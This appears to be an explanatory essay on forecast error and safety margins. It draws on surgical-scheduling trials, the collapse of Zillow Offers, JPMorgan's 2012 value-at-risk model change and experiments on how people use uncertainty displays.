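Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy*, ran a randomised trial of 683 patients having colorectal or gynaecological surgery at a New York cancer centre from April to June 2018. They randomised patients separately for each surgeon at each campus, so a slow surgeon's patients could not end up mostly in one group.

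Syfrah's *NCT03471377* (2018), a copy of the trial's registration, describes the two procedures. In the control group, the scheduling office kept the system's default length, used a figure from the surgeon's notes or made its own estimate. In the other group, a model calculated a new length at 3 a.m. on the day before surgery, and a manager overwrote the old estimate with it that morning. These are the average results in minutes:

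| Measure | Schedulers' estimates | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted length | 59.3 | 49.5 |
| Delay to the start of the following operation | 49.4 | 16.3 |
| Patient's time in the hospital before surgery | 173.3 | 148.1 |
| Time between operations | 70.6 | 69.1 |

The prediction error fell by only 17%, but the delay fell by 67%, and in colorectal surgery the delay fell from 70.2 minutes to 7.8. This is probably because schedulers had mostly underestimated how long operations would take. If a scheduler plans two hours for an operation that takes three, the next patient arrives an hour too soon. In Physician's Weekly's *Machine Learning Tool May Streamline OR Scheduling*, the researchers credit the model with reducing "the underpredicted skew" as well as the size of the errors.

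That hour was an accidental safety margin for the room, because a patient was nearly always waiting, and the model removed much of it. Subtracting the delay from the time before surgery leaves about 124 minutes in the control group and 132 in the model group. Patients in both groups therefore seem to have arrived about equally early for their planned start, but the planned start was closer to the real one in the model group. This is a rough check, since the two averages may cover slightly different patients.

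If the margin had been cut too far, surgeons would have had to wait for patients. The researchers measured surgeons' waiting by the time between operations, which did not rise, so by that test the smaller margin was still large enough. Patients still waited an average of 16 minutes past their planned start, so some of the old margin remained.

The trial gives less evidence about other harms. Its registration lists prediction error as the only outcome, and the published measures add delays, gaps and time before surgery. Neither includes overtime, cancelled operations, complications or the number of operations completed. Alik Farber, a surgeon, noted in a commentary that the trial also did not report patients' ratings of their experience. The time between operations stayed stable, which is some reassurance about overtime, because rooms that don't stand empty for longer should not finish later.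 *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* (Bellini, Russo and colleagues, 2024) lists no test of the model at another institution.

*A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system* (2019) reports on an earlier trial that looked for some of these harms. Researchers randomly assigned 207 operating days in a single suite to be scheduled using either past average lengths or a regression model. The model's forecasts of when the day would end were off by 7.2 minutes on average, compared with 30.8 for the past averages. With the model, the suite scheduled 379 operations, compared with 356 without it, and staff scored better on two measures of burnout. Rates of death and serious complications within 30 days were similar, at 2.2% and 3.2%, but with only about ten such events in each group, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the rate about half the time.

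### Would simple arithmetic do as well?

A published objection to the Memorial Sloan Kettering trial was that hospitals could get the same improvement without machine learning by adjusting for schedulers' bias. Strömblad and Wilson (2021) replied in the journal that had published the trial, in *Simply adjusting for schedulers’ bias in estimated case durations*. The trial cannot settle the question because no group had schedulers' estimates with the bias removed.

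Its numbers are compatible with the objection. The average error and its standard deviation give a root mean square error of 93.3 minutes for the schedulers and 82.5 for the model. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a constant underestimate of about 44 minutes by the schedulers would account for the whole difference (93.3² − 82.5² ≈ 44²). Adding 44 minutes to each of their estimates would then have matched the model's accuracy and could plausibly have cut the following patient's delay by the 33 minutes observed. The figures would also fit a smaller bias among the schedulers combined with better predictions by the model for individual patients.

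How much a correction helps depends on the hospital. In *CPT to RVU conversion improves model performance*, schedulers underestimated 49.3% of operations by more than a fifth and overestimated only 6.6% by that much, which left a lot of room for a simple arithmetic correction. *Identification of systematic underestimation (bias) of case durations during case scheduling* (2007) found an underestimate of just 22 minutes per eight hours at a university hospital and concluded that identifying this bias would not markedly reduce overtime.

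In *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, a model roughly halved the error score of the corrected estimates, from 51.7 minutes to 27.2, even though the schedule was almost unbiased to begin with. But the model used live data from the operation in progress, which comes too late to tell the next patient when to arrive.

Wang and Dexter (2022), in *More accurate, unbiased predictions of operating room times increase labor productivity*, say that correcting bias "requires just arithmetic" and that a fair test of machine learning should start from estimates with little bias. Correcting a bias puts back time that the schedule should already have included, but only a smaller spread of errors justifies a smaller safety margin.

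### A 40-minute error in a two-hour operation

Rosenthal and colleagues trained a newer model on 46,767 operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and tested it on 8,728 later ones. Its average error was 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 for the estimates built into the hospital's record system. The median operation took 142 minutes from the patient entering the room to leaving it, so the model's average error was still more than a quarter of that. The model underestimated 9.7% of operations by more than an hour, down from 13.8%.

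Few schedules have enough slack for errors of that size. In *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice*, Dexter, Fahy and Epstein (2026) advise hospitals to leave at most one hour between one surgeon's operations and the next surgeon's. Even if that whole hour were free, about one operation in ten would run past it.

Rare operations are even harder to predict. About 22% of the Pennsylvania cases had no usable history, and the model underestimated 23% of those by more than an hour. Dexter and colleagues found that about 44% of hospital operations in Florida were of a kind the hospital performed only once or twice that quarter. If a surgeon has two operations in a day, the chance that at least one is rare is 1 − 0.56², or 69%.

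For these operations, they recommend combining the records with the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate. If that estimate counts as much as three past cases, it gets 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, of the weight when the hospital has one past case, and 20% when it has twelve.

### How one late operation delays the rest

An overrun also delays every later patient in the room. Suppose a room has four operations, its errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, and no operation can start before its planned time. The root mean square error at Pennsylvania was 91 minutes for the old estimates and 61 for the model. The table gives the average delay in minutes with different amounts of slack after each operation:

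| Operation | Old estimates, 45 minutes of slack | Model, 30 minutes of slack | Model, no slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 27 | 18 | 42 |
| Fourth | 33 | 22 | 56 |

Cutting the slack by a third, the same proportion as the drop in forecast error, keeps the chance that an operation overruns its slack at 31% and shortens every delay. Removing the slack entirely makes every patient after the first wait longer than they did with the worse forecasts. These figures are approximate because the real errors don't follow a bell curve, with many small misses and a few very large ones.

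Delays build up because a late finish pushes back the next operation, while an early finish saves no time if the next patient isn't there. In a schedule with no slack between operations, the fourth operation is delayed by 56 minutes on average, but this would fall to 42 if every patient were ready early enough to use any free time. Having patients arrive less early therefore adds more delay when the schedule has no slack.

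Delay can also spread between rooms. Lex, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict-Then-Optimize Elective Orthopedic Surgery Scheduling*, simulated two years of hip and knee replacements at a hospital with five operating rooms. A neural network predicted the length of each operation, and an optimiser then chose patients from the waiting list to fill the week. The most flexible version, which let surgeons work in any room at any time, did worst, although in theory it should have produced the best schedules. In one typical setting it caused 1,435 minutes of overtime a week, compared with 1,041 when each surgeon kept one room all day. The researchers attribute this to surgeons being late for their next operation in another room when one ran long.

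With one surgeon per room, schedules based on the model had a third less overtime than those based on average lengths (1,041 minutes against 1,562), but more idle time (261 minutes against 141). They were still too full. Lex and colleagues counted a minute of overtime as twice as bad as an idle minute, so by the newsvendor rule a room should finish on time two days out of three, but the rooms finished about 31 minutes late on average. The optimiser treated the predictions as exact and booked about 125 operations a week, when a schedule made with perfect knowledge of every length had space for only 119.

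Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero (2026), in *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling*, build slack into the schedule from the start. Each operation gets its average length plus a buffer of σ × √((1 − α)/α), where σ is the standard deviation of its length and α is the highest acceptable chance of an overrun. For α = 10% the buffer is 3σ, compared with 1.28σ under a bell curve, because the formula holds for any distribution with that average and σ. Very few operations would fit if each got that much time, so the software sets α separately for each one, giving more protection where an overrun would do the most damage.

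Caserta and colleagues replayed the records of a Madrid hospital and compared the method with schedules based on average lengths. Delays of more than 90 minutes fell by 97% and total overtime by 42%. The 95th-percentile delay fell by about 620 minutes, so the worst delays in the comparison schedules exceeded ten hours. A real hospital would have cancelled or moved operations long before that, so the replay probably overstates the benefit. They treat the replay as evidence of how buffers stop delays from building up, not as an estimate of what other hospitals would gain.

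### Booking more hours on the strength of a better forecast

Accurate forecasts do not by themselves let a hospital operate on more patients. According to Dexter and colleagues, halving the average forecast error without any other change reduced the number of operations per room by 1%, because long operations that no longer seemed to fit went to later dates. Wang and Dexter found that productivity rises only if the hospital also books more hours. In their example, booking 11.5 hours a day instead of 10.5 raises productivity by about 6%, while staff still work 12-hour shifts and have less than a 10% risk of staying late.

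That gain comes from cutting the margin at the end of the day from 90 minutes to 30. If operations fill the booked hours and the day's total error follows a bell curve, a hospital with a 10% risk of running late would need errors two-thirds smaller to keep the same risk. A hospital with a 1% risk that was willing to accept 10% would need errors 39% smaller. The Pennsylvania model reduced the root mean square error by 33% per operation, and the New York model by 12%. On those figures, a hospital that booked the extra hour would cut its margin by more than the forecast had improved, and its staff would work late more often.

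Dexter and colleagues also propose a margin that several rooms share. For every three or four fully booked rooms, the hospital plans one extra room, which takes the next patient from whichever room is running late. Like the hospitals' shared saline depot, the extra room helps less if the others tend to run late at the same time, for example because they share staff or equipment.

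## Zillow Offers: buying houses on a forecast with a thin margin

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, bought homes for cash from 2018 to 2021 based on price forecasts. In 2021 its forecasts for thousands of those homes were wrong in the same direction, much as operating rooms can all run late on the same day.

### The business and its 2% band

Zillow opened its house-buying service, Zillow Offers, in April 2018. When a homeowner asked for an offer, an algorithm and a team of pricing analysts estimated what the house was worth. Zillow paid cash, made repairs and put the house back on the market. People in the trade call such firms iBuyers, short for instant buyers.

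Zillow had to forecast each house's price three to six months ahead, when it would probably resell the house. The gap between that forecast and Zillow's offer was its safety margin, which had to cover repairs, selling costs and any error in the forecast. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by its investors, explains that Zillow kept the gap small because it wanted to buy many houses, and a large profit on each would have sent sellers elsewhere.

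Zillow told its shareholders that its average result per house would stay within 200 basis points, or 2%, of breaking even. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, it described its aim as becoming "a market maker, not a market risk taker", meaning a dealer who earns a little on every trade without betting on prices. Salandro's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* cites a report that Zillow later tried to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. At that price, 2% is $8,000.

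A 2% band is wide for an average over thousands of houses if the errors are independent. If the forecast for a single house typically misses by 8%, the average over 9,800 houses would typically be off by less than 0.1%. But if the forecast for the whole housing market is wrong, the errors add up, as they did for the hospitals that shared one forecast.

### From fast buying to closure

Early in 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted, so its offers looked low. On the November earnings call, the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said the company had decided to buy faster after its first-quarter results (Zillow Group (2021)). Investors allege that managers then added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices under a programme called Project Ketchup, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington,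 *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024)).

Zillow did very well at first, earning an average of 5.76% on its houses in the second quarter, before interest. On 5 August it told investors that better pricing models had driven the surge in buying. The lead investor's filing, *Brief in Opposition* (Jaeger, 2026), quotes analysts who took the speed of the business as a sign that the algorithm worked.

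Price growth slowed sharply that summer, and Zillow was left with houses it had bought on the assumption of faster growth. On 18 October it paused buying and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later a report by the bank KeyBanc showed that Zillow was offering about two-thirds of its houses for less than it had paid. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about 25% of its workforce. In its results release (Zillow Group, 2021), the company reported a write-down of about $304 million on houses it already owned and predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought.

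| | Average result per house | On a $400,000 house |
|---|---|---|
| Target band | −2% to +2% | −$8,000 to +$8,000 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | +5.76% | +$23,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2021, expected | −5% to −7% | −$20,000 to −$28,000 |

The second-quarter profit was already a warning. It was almost three times as far above target as the plan allowed, so the forecast had missed by far more than the plan assumed, and a forecast that can be 6% too low can probably be 6% too high. A company that checked its errors in both directions would have widened its margin at that point, but Zillow was buying houses faster.

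### Why a buyer ends up with the houses it overvalued

A firm can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose 1,000 owners ask for offers on houses that are each worth $400,000. The algorithm overvalues 300 of the houses by $20,000, undervalues another 300 by $20,000 and values the other 400 correctly, so its average error is zero. The firm offers each owner the algorithm's estimate.

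Suppose also that 10% of owners accept a correct offer, and that this share rises or falls by half a percentage point for each $1,000 the offer is too high or too low. Then 20% accept the high offers and nobody accepts the low ones. The firm buys 60 overvalued houses and 40 correctly valued ones, and overpays by an average of $12,000, or 3%, which exceeds Zillow's whole band even before repair costs.

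The firm can lower its offers to allow for this, or raise them to buy more:

| Offer | Houses bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate minus $12,000 | 58 | $2,500 | $0.1 million |
| Estimate | 100 | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
| Estimate plus $28,000 (7%) | 240 | $33,000 | $7.9 million |

Taking $12,000 off every offer does not remove a $12,000 overpayment, because the owners who still accept are mostly those whose houses were overvalued. It also reduces the firm's purchases by 42%. If the firm instead raises every offer by 7%, its purchases more than double, and to outsiders this growth looks just like the effect of a better algorithm.

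The acceptance rates in the example are invented, except the overall 10%, which matches the share of serious sellers who accepted Zillow's offers. The example also leaves out details that owners know about but the algorithm has no data on, such as a damp basement. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, points out that quick offers leave no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer depends on what the seller reports. Economists call the result adverse selection, where the people keenest to sell are those whose houses are worth less than they look.

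The evidence that selection hurt Zillow is suggestive but indirect. The business-school teaching case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) gives it as one possible reason for the failure. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America check of more than 300 Zillow houses. In Austin, Zillow had paid prices that implied a rise of 27% a year since each house last sold, while the city's average over five years was 6% a year. Zillow would show this pattern if it had mostly bought houses it overvalued, but also if it had bought during a boom and added 7% to its offers, and the city's five-year average includes calmer years.

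A direct test would compare the forecast error on houses Zillow bought with the error on houses whose owners refused its offer and sold to someone else. Zillow does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Selection among sellers can explain why Zillow's loss was so large. Owners accepted more of its offers when they were too high, so the firm bought the most houses when it was overpaying and made a good profit on relatively few when its offers were too low. But this selection also occurred while Zillow was making money, so it cannot by itself explain the swing from profit to loss.

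### Four explanations for the loss

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecast. An analyst on the call asked how much of the swing came from overly optimistic forecasts and how much from the housing market, given that prices were still rising. Parker said the short answer was forecasting. The arithmetic supports this. If a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by 0.5%, a house sells after six months for about 6% less than forecast, although prices never fell.

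Zillow based its 2% band on historical data and simulations, and models tend to look more accurate on past data than they prove to be on new data. Barton said the errors were much larger than the company had modelled as possible. In terms of the safety-stock rule, Zillow used too small a σ.

The investors allege that Zillow deliberately overpaid to catch up with its competitors and hid this from shareholders. Zillow says in its petition that it adjusted prices to avoid offering sellers too little, and that the adjustments turned out to be too large when the market cooled. In both accounts, people raised the algorithm's prices, and the resulting prices were too high.

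No court has decided between them. The judges who let the investors sue as a group did not rule on whether the allegations were true, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (docket, *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company agreed later that month to pay $212.5 million to end the case. The settlement still needs a court's approval.

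The overlays make this an unusual case of overconfidence in an algorithm. Managers who added 7% to its prices clearly thought those prices were too low. The company seems instead to have put too much trust in its estimate of how far the prices could be wrong. Pressure to buy more houses then used up the remaining margin.

Zillow first publicly blamed a shortage of renovation labour, but that accounts for less of the loss than the prices it paid for houses. Delays did push some sales into the next quarter, and Parker said that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand. The investors allege that Zillow caused part of the backlog by cutting contractors' pay and the amount of work it gave them. But in the release, Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to having paid more for houses than its estimates of their future selling prices.

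The backlog probably made the forecast error worse, because the longer a house waits for repairs, the further ahead Zillow has to forecast its price. In the example above, the error would have been only about 3% if the house had sold after three months.

Within about two years, Zillow had to forecast prices through a pandemic, a brief freeze in sales and a boom. Barton did not use these unusual conditions as an excuse, saying it would be naive to assume that such events would not happen again. A margin that is adequate only in ordinary years is too small for a business that holds thousands of houses every year.

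The forecast error and the higher offers together therefore explain most of the loss. Neither side has published figures that would show how much each contributed, such as the average overlay on the houses Zillow bought.

### The cash behind the margin

Zillow survived because its own capital served as a second margin. It ended the third quarter with $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its advertising business earned $130 million before tax that quarter. The two sets of losses on houses totaled about $550 million, or roughly $30,000 for each of the 18,000 houses Zillow owned or had agreed to buy.

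Barton said that the business might need to be 10 or 20 times larger to offer sellers a competitive price and still make a steady profit. At 10 times the size, the same percentage error would have cost about $5.5 billion, more than all the cash the company had. Closing the business was a reasonable response to the new estimate of the error, because a margin wide enough to cover the true error would have driven away most sellers, and the thin margin put the whole company at risk.

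During Zillow's pause in October 2021, Offerpad, another large house-buying firm, said it would keep expanding (RISMedia, 2021). Using data from 2013 to 2018, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* that such firms earned a spread of about 5%, which a forecasting error like Zillow's would eliminate.

Widening the spread only partly helps, because owners of correctly valued houses are the first to refuse a lower offer. The alternative is to buy only houses that an algorithm can price well. Gregor Matvos, one of the researchers, told Vanek Smith and Ma of NPR that the firms concentrated on places with standardised houses in a narrow price range, such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas.

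Accuracy matters more here than in the storeroom, where halving the error halves the margin needed. If the algorithm in the example missed by $10,000 instead of $20,000, the firm would still buy 100 houses, but the average overpayment would fall by three-quarters, from $12,000 to $3,000. Larger errors likewise raise the overpayment more than proportionally. Tomasz Piskorski, another of the researchers, writes in a Columbia Business School article that a valuation error just above 5% can attract owners of problem houses, which raises losses until the firms lose most of their market share. A house-buying firm that expands from standard houses into unusual ones therefore needs a wider margin on every purchase, and fewer sellers will accept it.

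## JPMorgan in 2012: a new risk model that halved the measured risk

Zillow decided for itself how much money to keep in case its forecasts were wrong, but regulators set a minimum for banks that depends partly on loss forecasts from the banks' own models. Banks also use these forecasts to limit what their traders may hold. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, went over its limit. The bank adopted a new model, based on ordinary statistics rather than AI, that cut the forecast in half. JPMorgan tied its limits directly to the forecast, so the lower forecast automatically made room for larger positions. The unit went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

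### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile forecast of losses. It is the amount that a day's loss should stay below with a stated probability, usually 95% or 99%. A unit with a 95% VaR of $67 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, or 12 to 13 days a year, but VaR does not measure how much more. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the main public investigation of the case, sometimes wrongly describes VaR as the most a unit could lose in a day. Many people in Grand Forks also misread the 49-foot forecast as a maximum.

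JPMorgan calculated VaR by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. On a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days is 1.65 standard deviations, the same as the 95% quantile, which is probably why the bank treated the result as a 95% VaR.

The bank set a VaR limit for each unit and one for the whole firm, so a lower VaR allowed larger positions under the same limit. The bank also used a 99% VaR to help calculate its risk-weighted assets, a total of what a bank owns, adjusted for risk. Regulators use that total to decide how much capital the bank needs as a safety margin against losses, so a lower VaR also reduced the capital required.

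### Four days over the limit

The unit, the Chief Investment Office, managed $350 billion of deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are in effect bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The unit's VaR limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million.

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | The traders' purchases push both the unit and the bank over their limits |
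| 20 January | Risk staff tell senior executives that a new model will cut the unit's VaR by 44% |
| 23 January | Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approves a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank |
| 27 January | The unit's VaR is $132 million on the old model and $66 million on the new one |
| 30 January | The bank's model reviewers approve the new model |
| 23 March | The head of the unit orders the traders to stop |
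| 13 April | The bank publishes an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the unit |
| 10 May | The bank returns to the old model and restates the average as $129 million |

The new model halved the measured risk, but the bank left the unit's limit at $95 million, equivalent to about $190 million on the old model. Staff had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million, but even that would have been equivalent to about $140 million. A limit of about $47 million would have been as strict as before.

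A risk officer had calculated that each extra $1 billion of the main index the traders were buying added about $1 million to the old VaR. If the new model halved that increase too, the traders could buy roughly $58 billion more before using up the $29 million between the new VaR and the limit. Under the old model, the unit was already $37 million over the limit. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

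The new number also misled people outside the bank. When newspapers reported the trades in April, the bank referred an analyst who asked about them to its published VaR. Two days later it reported a VaR of $67 million, close to the previous quarter's figure, although the portfolio had tripled. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*, the bank told the US securities regulator that the new model was an "interim change", which it had reversed by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, told Senate investigators that a jump to $129 million would have made him ask questions.

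### How the bank built and ran the model

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the unit, had never designed a VaR model before. He built this one in about two months, under pressure from Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders. According to a document explaining the method, the new model would generally give higher VaR figures. Hagan told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had never fully understood the old model, so he did not know exactly why his gave lower figures.

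The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months. This time the reviewers did little testing against past results and did not compare the two models. They noticed that staff entered the data into spreadsheets by hand, called the process "error prone" and asked the unit to automate it. They approved the model anyway, and nobody automated it. Hagan typed in the trading data each day, which often took hours.

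The bank's internal task force also found an error in a spreadsheet formula. The model needed the relative change in each hazard rate, an estimate of how likely a company is to default. The spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the right answer is 0.2/1.1, or 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2/2.2, or 9%. Because the sum is twice the average, every change came out at half its true size.

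That error alone could have cut VaR by about half, but it was probably not the only cause. By 6 April the new model gave $68 million, about a third of the old model's $192 million. The new model also contained a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved.

### Did the limit choose the model?

JPMorgan approved the model while the unit was over its limit, so the bank may have chosen the model because it wanted larger positions, and not only because it trusted a faulty forecast.

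The emails support this second account. In December 2011, before the breach, Martin-Artajo proposed cutting the unit's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, with $7 billion coming from model changes and only $2 billion from smaller positions. During the breach, the unit's chief risk officer called the new model the more important of two remedies. Martin-Artajo then told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the groups that checked models. The bank's task force concluded that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

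JPMorgan, however, told the Senate investigators that work on the model had begun in 2011 to comply with new international capital rules, not to give traders more room. It also considered the old model too cautious. Hagan pointed out that the bank had no losses above its VaR in the previous year, when about 12 would be expected with a 95% VaR.

That is a serious argument, because if the old model had been accurate and the days independent, a year with no such loss would have had a chance of about three in a million. If daily results followed a bell curve, the old figure would have had to be about 1.7 times the correct 95% VaR to give such a year an even chance. The correct VaR would then have been about 60% of the old figure, close to the 56% that would remain after the 44% cut the staff predicted. However, the record may describe the whole bank better than one portfolio, and it comes from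 a year when the portfolio was much smaller.

The two accounts are compatible. The unit wanted a lower number before the breach and had some honest reasons to think it was right, but the breach affected how quickly and carefully the bank checked it. When investigators told Hagan that his model had cut VaR by 50% on its first day, he mouthed "wow". A cut that surprised the model's designer should have prompted questions in January, but the people who saw it then had been waiting for a lower number.

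The task force's judgement of senior management deserves more caution than its findings about the spreadsheets. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force described its views of Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own conclusions. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) was blunter about the Chief Investment Office, calling its judgement, execution and escalation of problems "poor".

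### Would the old model have stopped the losses?

Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk and "contributed to what happened". An OCC official told the investigators that without the new model the traders would have had to reduce their risk. Under the old model, the unit would have exceeded its limit continuously from mid-January, and the whole bank would have exceeded its own limit in February, March, April and May.

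But a limit works only if the bank enforces it, and Dimon had approved the January increase in the limit in a two-word email. The unit also dismissed a warning from the comprehensive risk measure, a separate model that did not depend on the new VaR model and estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a very bad year. For the positions held on 22 February it gave $6.3 billion, more than three times the figure from early January. The unit's chief market risk officer wrote that the results "look like garbage". The head of the model explained that the increase came from $33 billion of new positions, but the traders disputed this and kept buying.

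In a 2013 letter to regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Senator Carl Levin cited the $6.3 billion estimate as evidence that some risk models are accurate. Its closeness to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion was partly luck, because it was a 99% level for a year of severe market stress, whereas 2012 was fairly calm, and the traders added more positions after it was calculated. It was still a far better guide than the VaR, and it was available early enough that the bank could have prevented the large purchases of late March.

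The old VaR would also have been too low by April. It was $192 million on 6 April, and four days later the unit recorded a loss of $415 million. If losses followed a bell curve, one that large would occur about once in 20 years. Some of it may have been older losses, since the traders had been overvaluing their positions. At the end of March, the unit also held $82 billion of one index, about half of that market, so it could not sell without driving down the price. A VaR based on past price changes leaves out the effect of the bank's own selling.

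Keeping the old model would therefore probably have reduced the loss, if the bank had enforced its limit. Nobody has published an estimate of the reduction, which would require separating losses on the January positions from losses on later purchases.

### A margin that grows when the model misses

International rules already raise a bank's required capital with the number of times its losses exceed VaR. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, introduced this response to models that understate risk in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). An airline's legal fuel reserve, by contrast, stays the same however badly the airline's predictions perform.

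The current version is in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. A bank compares its 99% VaR with its results on each of the past 250 trading days. It counts the days when its actual loss exceeded VaR and, separately, the days when the previous evening's positions would have lost more than VaR at the new prices. A day with missing data also counts as exceeding VaR. The larger count sets a multiplier on the capital the bank's model requires.

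Suppose a bank's model estimates that the bank must prepare for a loss of $200 million. With three misses in the past year, the multiplier is 1.50 and the bank needs $300 million. With seven, it is 1.83 and the bank needs $366 million. The last two columns give the chance of each number of misses, first if the model is accurate and then if the true σ is 1.5 times the model's figure, as in the storeroom example. Both assume that daily results are independent and follow a bell curve.

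| Misses in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital required | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if the true σ is 1.5 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $300 million | 89% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.70 | $340 million | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.76 | $352 million | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 1.83 | $366 million | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 1.88 | $376 million | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 1.92 | $384 million | 0.1% | 2.9% |
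| 10 or more | 2.00 | $400 million | 0.03% | 94% |

The thresholds separate good models from bad ones fairly well, but an accurate model still has about one chance in nine of triggering a higher capital requirement for its bank in a given year. The Basel Committee therefore treats five to nine misses as a reason to doubt the model and ten or more as near-certain evidence of a problem.

The multiplier alone does not remove the incentive to understate risk. A bank whose true risk figure is $200 million normally needs $300 million of capital if its model is accurate. If a new model halves the figure to $100 million, the bank will have about 31 misses a year and the highest multiplier, but it will need only $200 million of capital, a third less.

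The stronger deterrent is that supervisors can forbid a bank to use a model that performs badly. A trading desk with more than 12 misses in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch to a standard formula that the bank does not control.

Counting misses is also a slow way to detect a faulty model. If JPMorgan's new model understated the portfolio's σ by half, losses would have exceeded a 99% VaR on about one day in eight, and the fifth miss would have come after about 41 trading days, around 27 March. The head of the unit had told the traders to stop four days before that. Frequent model changes also make the record of misses harder to interpret. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, by early 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for this portfolio since January 2012.

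Comparing the old and new models would have revealed the gap on the first day and given the bank a reason to find out which was right before its traders used the extra room under the risk limit. The Senate subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially reduce measured risk, and Levin's letter asked regulators to limit banks' freedom to design their own risk models.

Counting misses ignores their size. Against a VaR of $100 million, a loss of $101 million and a loss of $1 billion each count as one miss. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, reflects size. US regulators proposed new market-risk rules in March 2026. These would introduce expected shortfall for banks that use their own models, alongside a standard formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The rules would apply to every firm with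 enough trading activity, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026).

The Basel test depends on a model's results, not on how it works, so a bank that forecast its losses with machine learning would face the same count and multipliers. It could likewise change the model and keep the limit.

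## Ways of showing uncertainty, and what they did to decisions

JPMorgan had a quantile forecast of its losses and still took positions that were far too large, so telling people about uncertainty doesn't guarantee that they will keep a good safety margin. Much depends on how the forecaster presents the uncertainty. Researchers have compared the common formats in experiments where people decide how much to produce, when to leave for a bus or whether to salt an icy road. AI systems made the forecasts in only some of these experiments, but designers of AI systems choose among the same formats.

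### A single number

A person who sees only a point forecast has to guess how far off it might be. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had students manage a town's winter roads in a computer game. Each night the players saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, then either paid $1,000 for salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the road froze. When players described their strategy, the most common cutoff for salting was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, which means many players kept a small margin on their own.

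That margin did not grow when the forecasts got worse. Halfway through the game, the researchers doubled the forecast's typical error, which made a freeze more likely at the same forecast temperature. On nights when salting was the right choice in both halves, players who saw no probabilities salted 63% of the time in the first half and 58% in the second. They seem to have lost trust in the forecast and gambled on not salting, although the larger error called for more caution.

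Fernandes, Walls and colleagues found a similar weakness in predictions that give a single time (*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, 2018). In their game, 408 people used a transit app's bus predictions to choose when to arrive at the stop over 40 rounds. They earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost coins for time spent waiting, and missing the bus made them late. People who saw a single predicted time ended up earning about 92% of the best possible average and hardly improved with practice.

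### A prediction interval

A prediction interval gives information about error that a point forecast leaves out, so it should help people make decisions. In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) tested this by asking people how many units of several products to make for the following week. For some people, a missing unit cost twice as much as a surplus one, and for others the reverse. Each person saw a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval.

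The intervals did not improve decisions. They also made people respond less to the difference in costs, so those who most needed to adjust their production up or down adjusted it less than people who saw only a single number.

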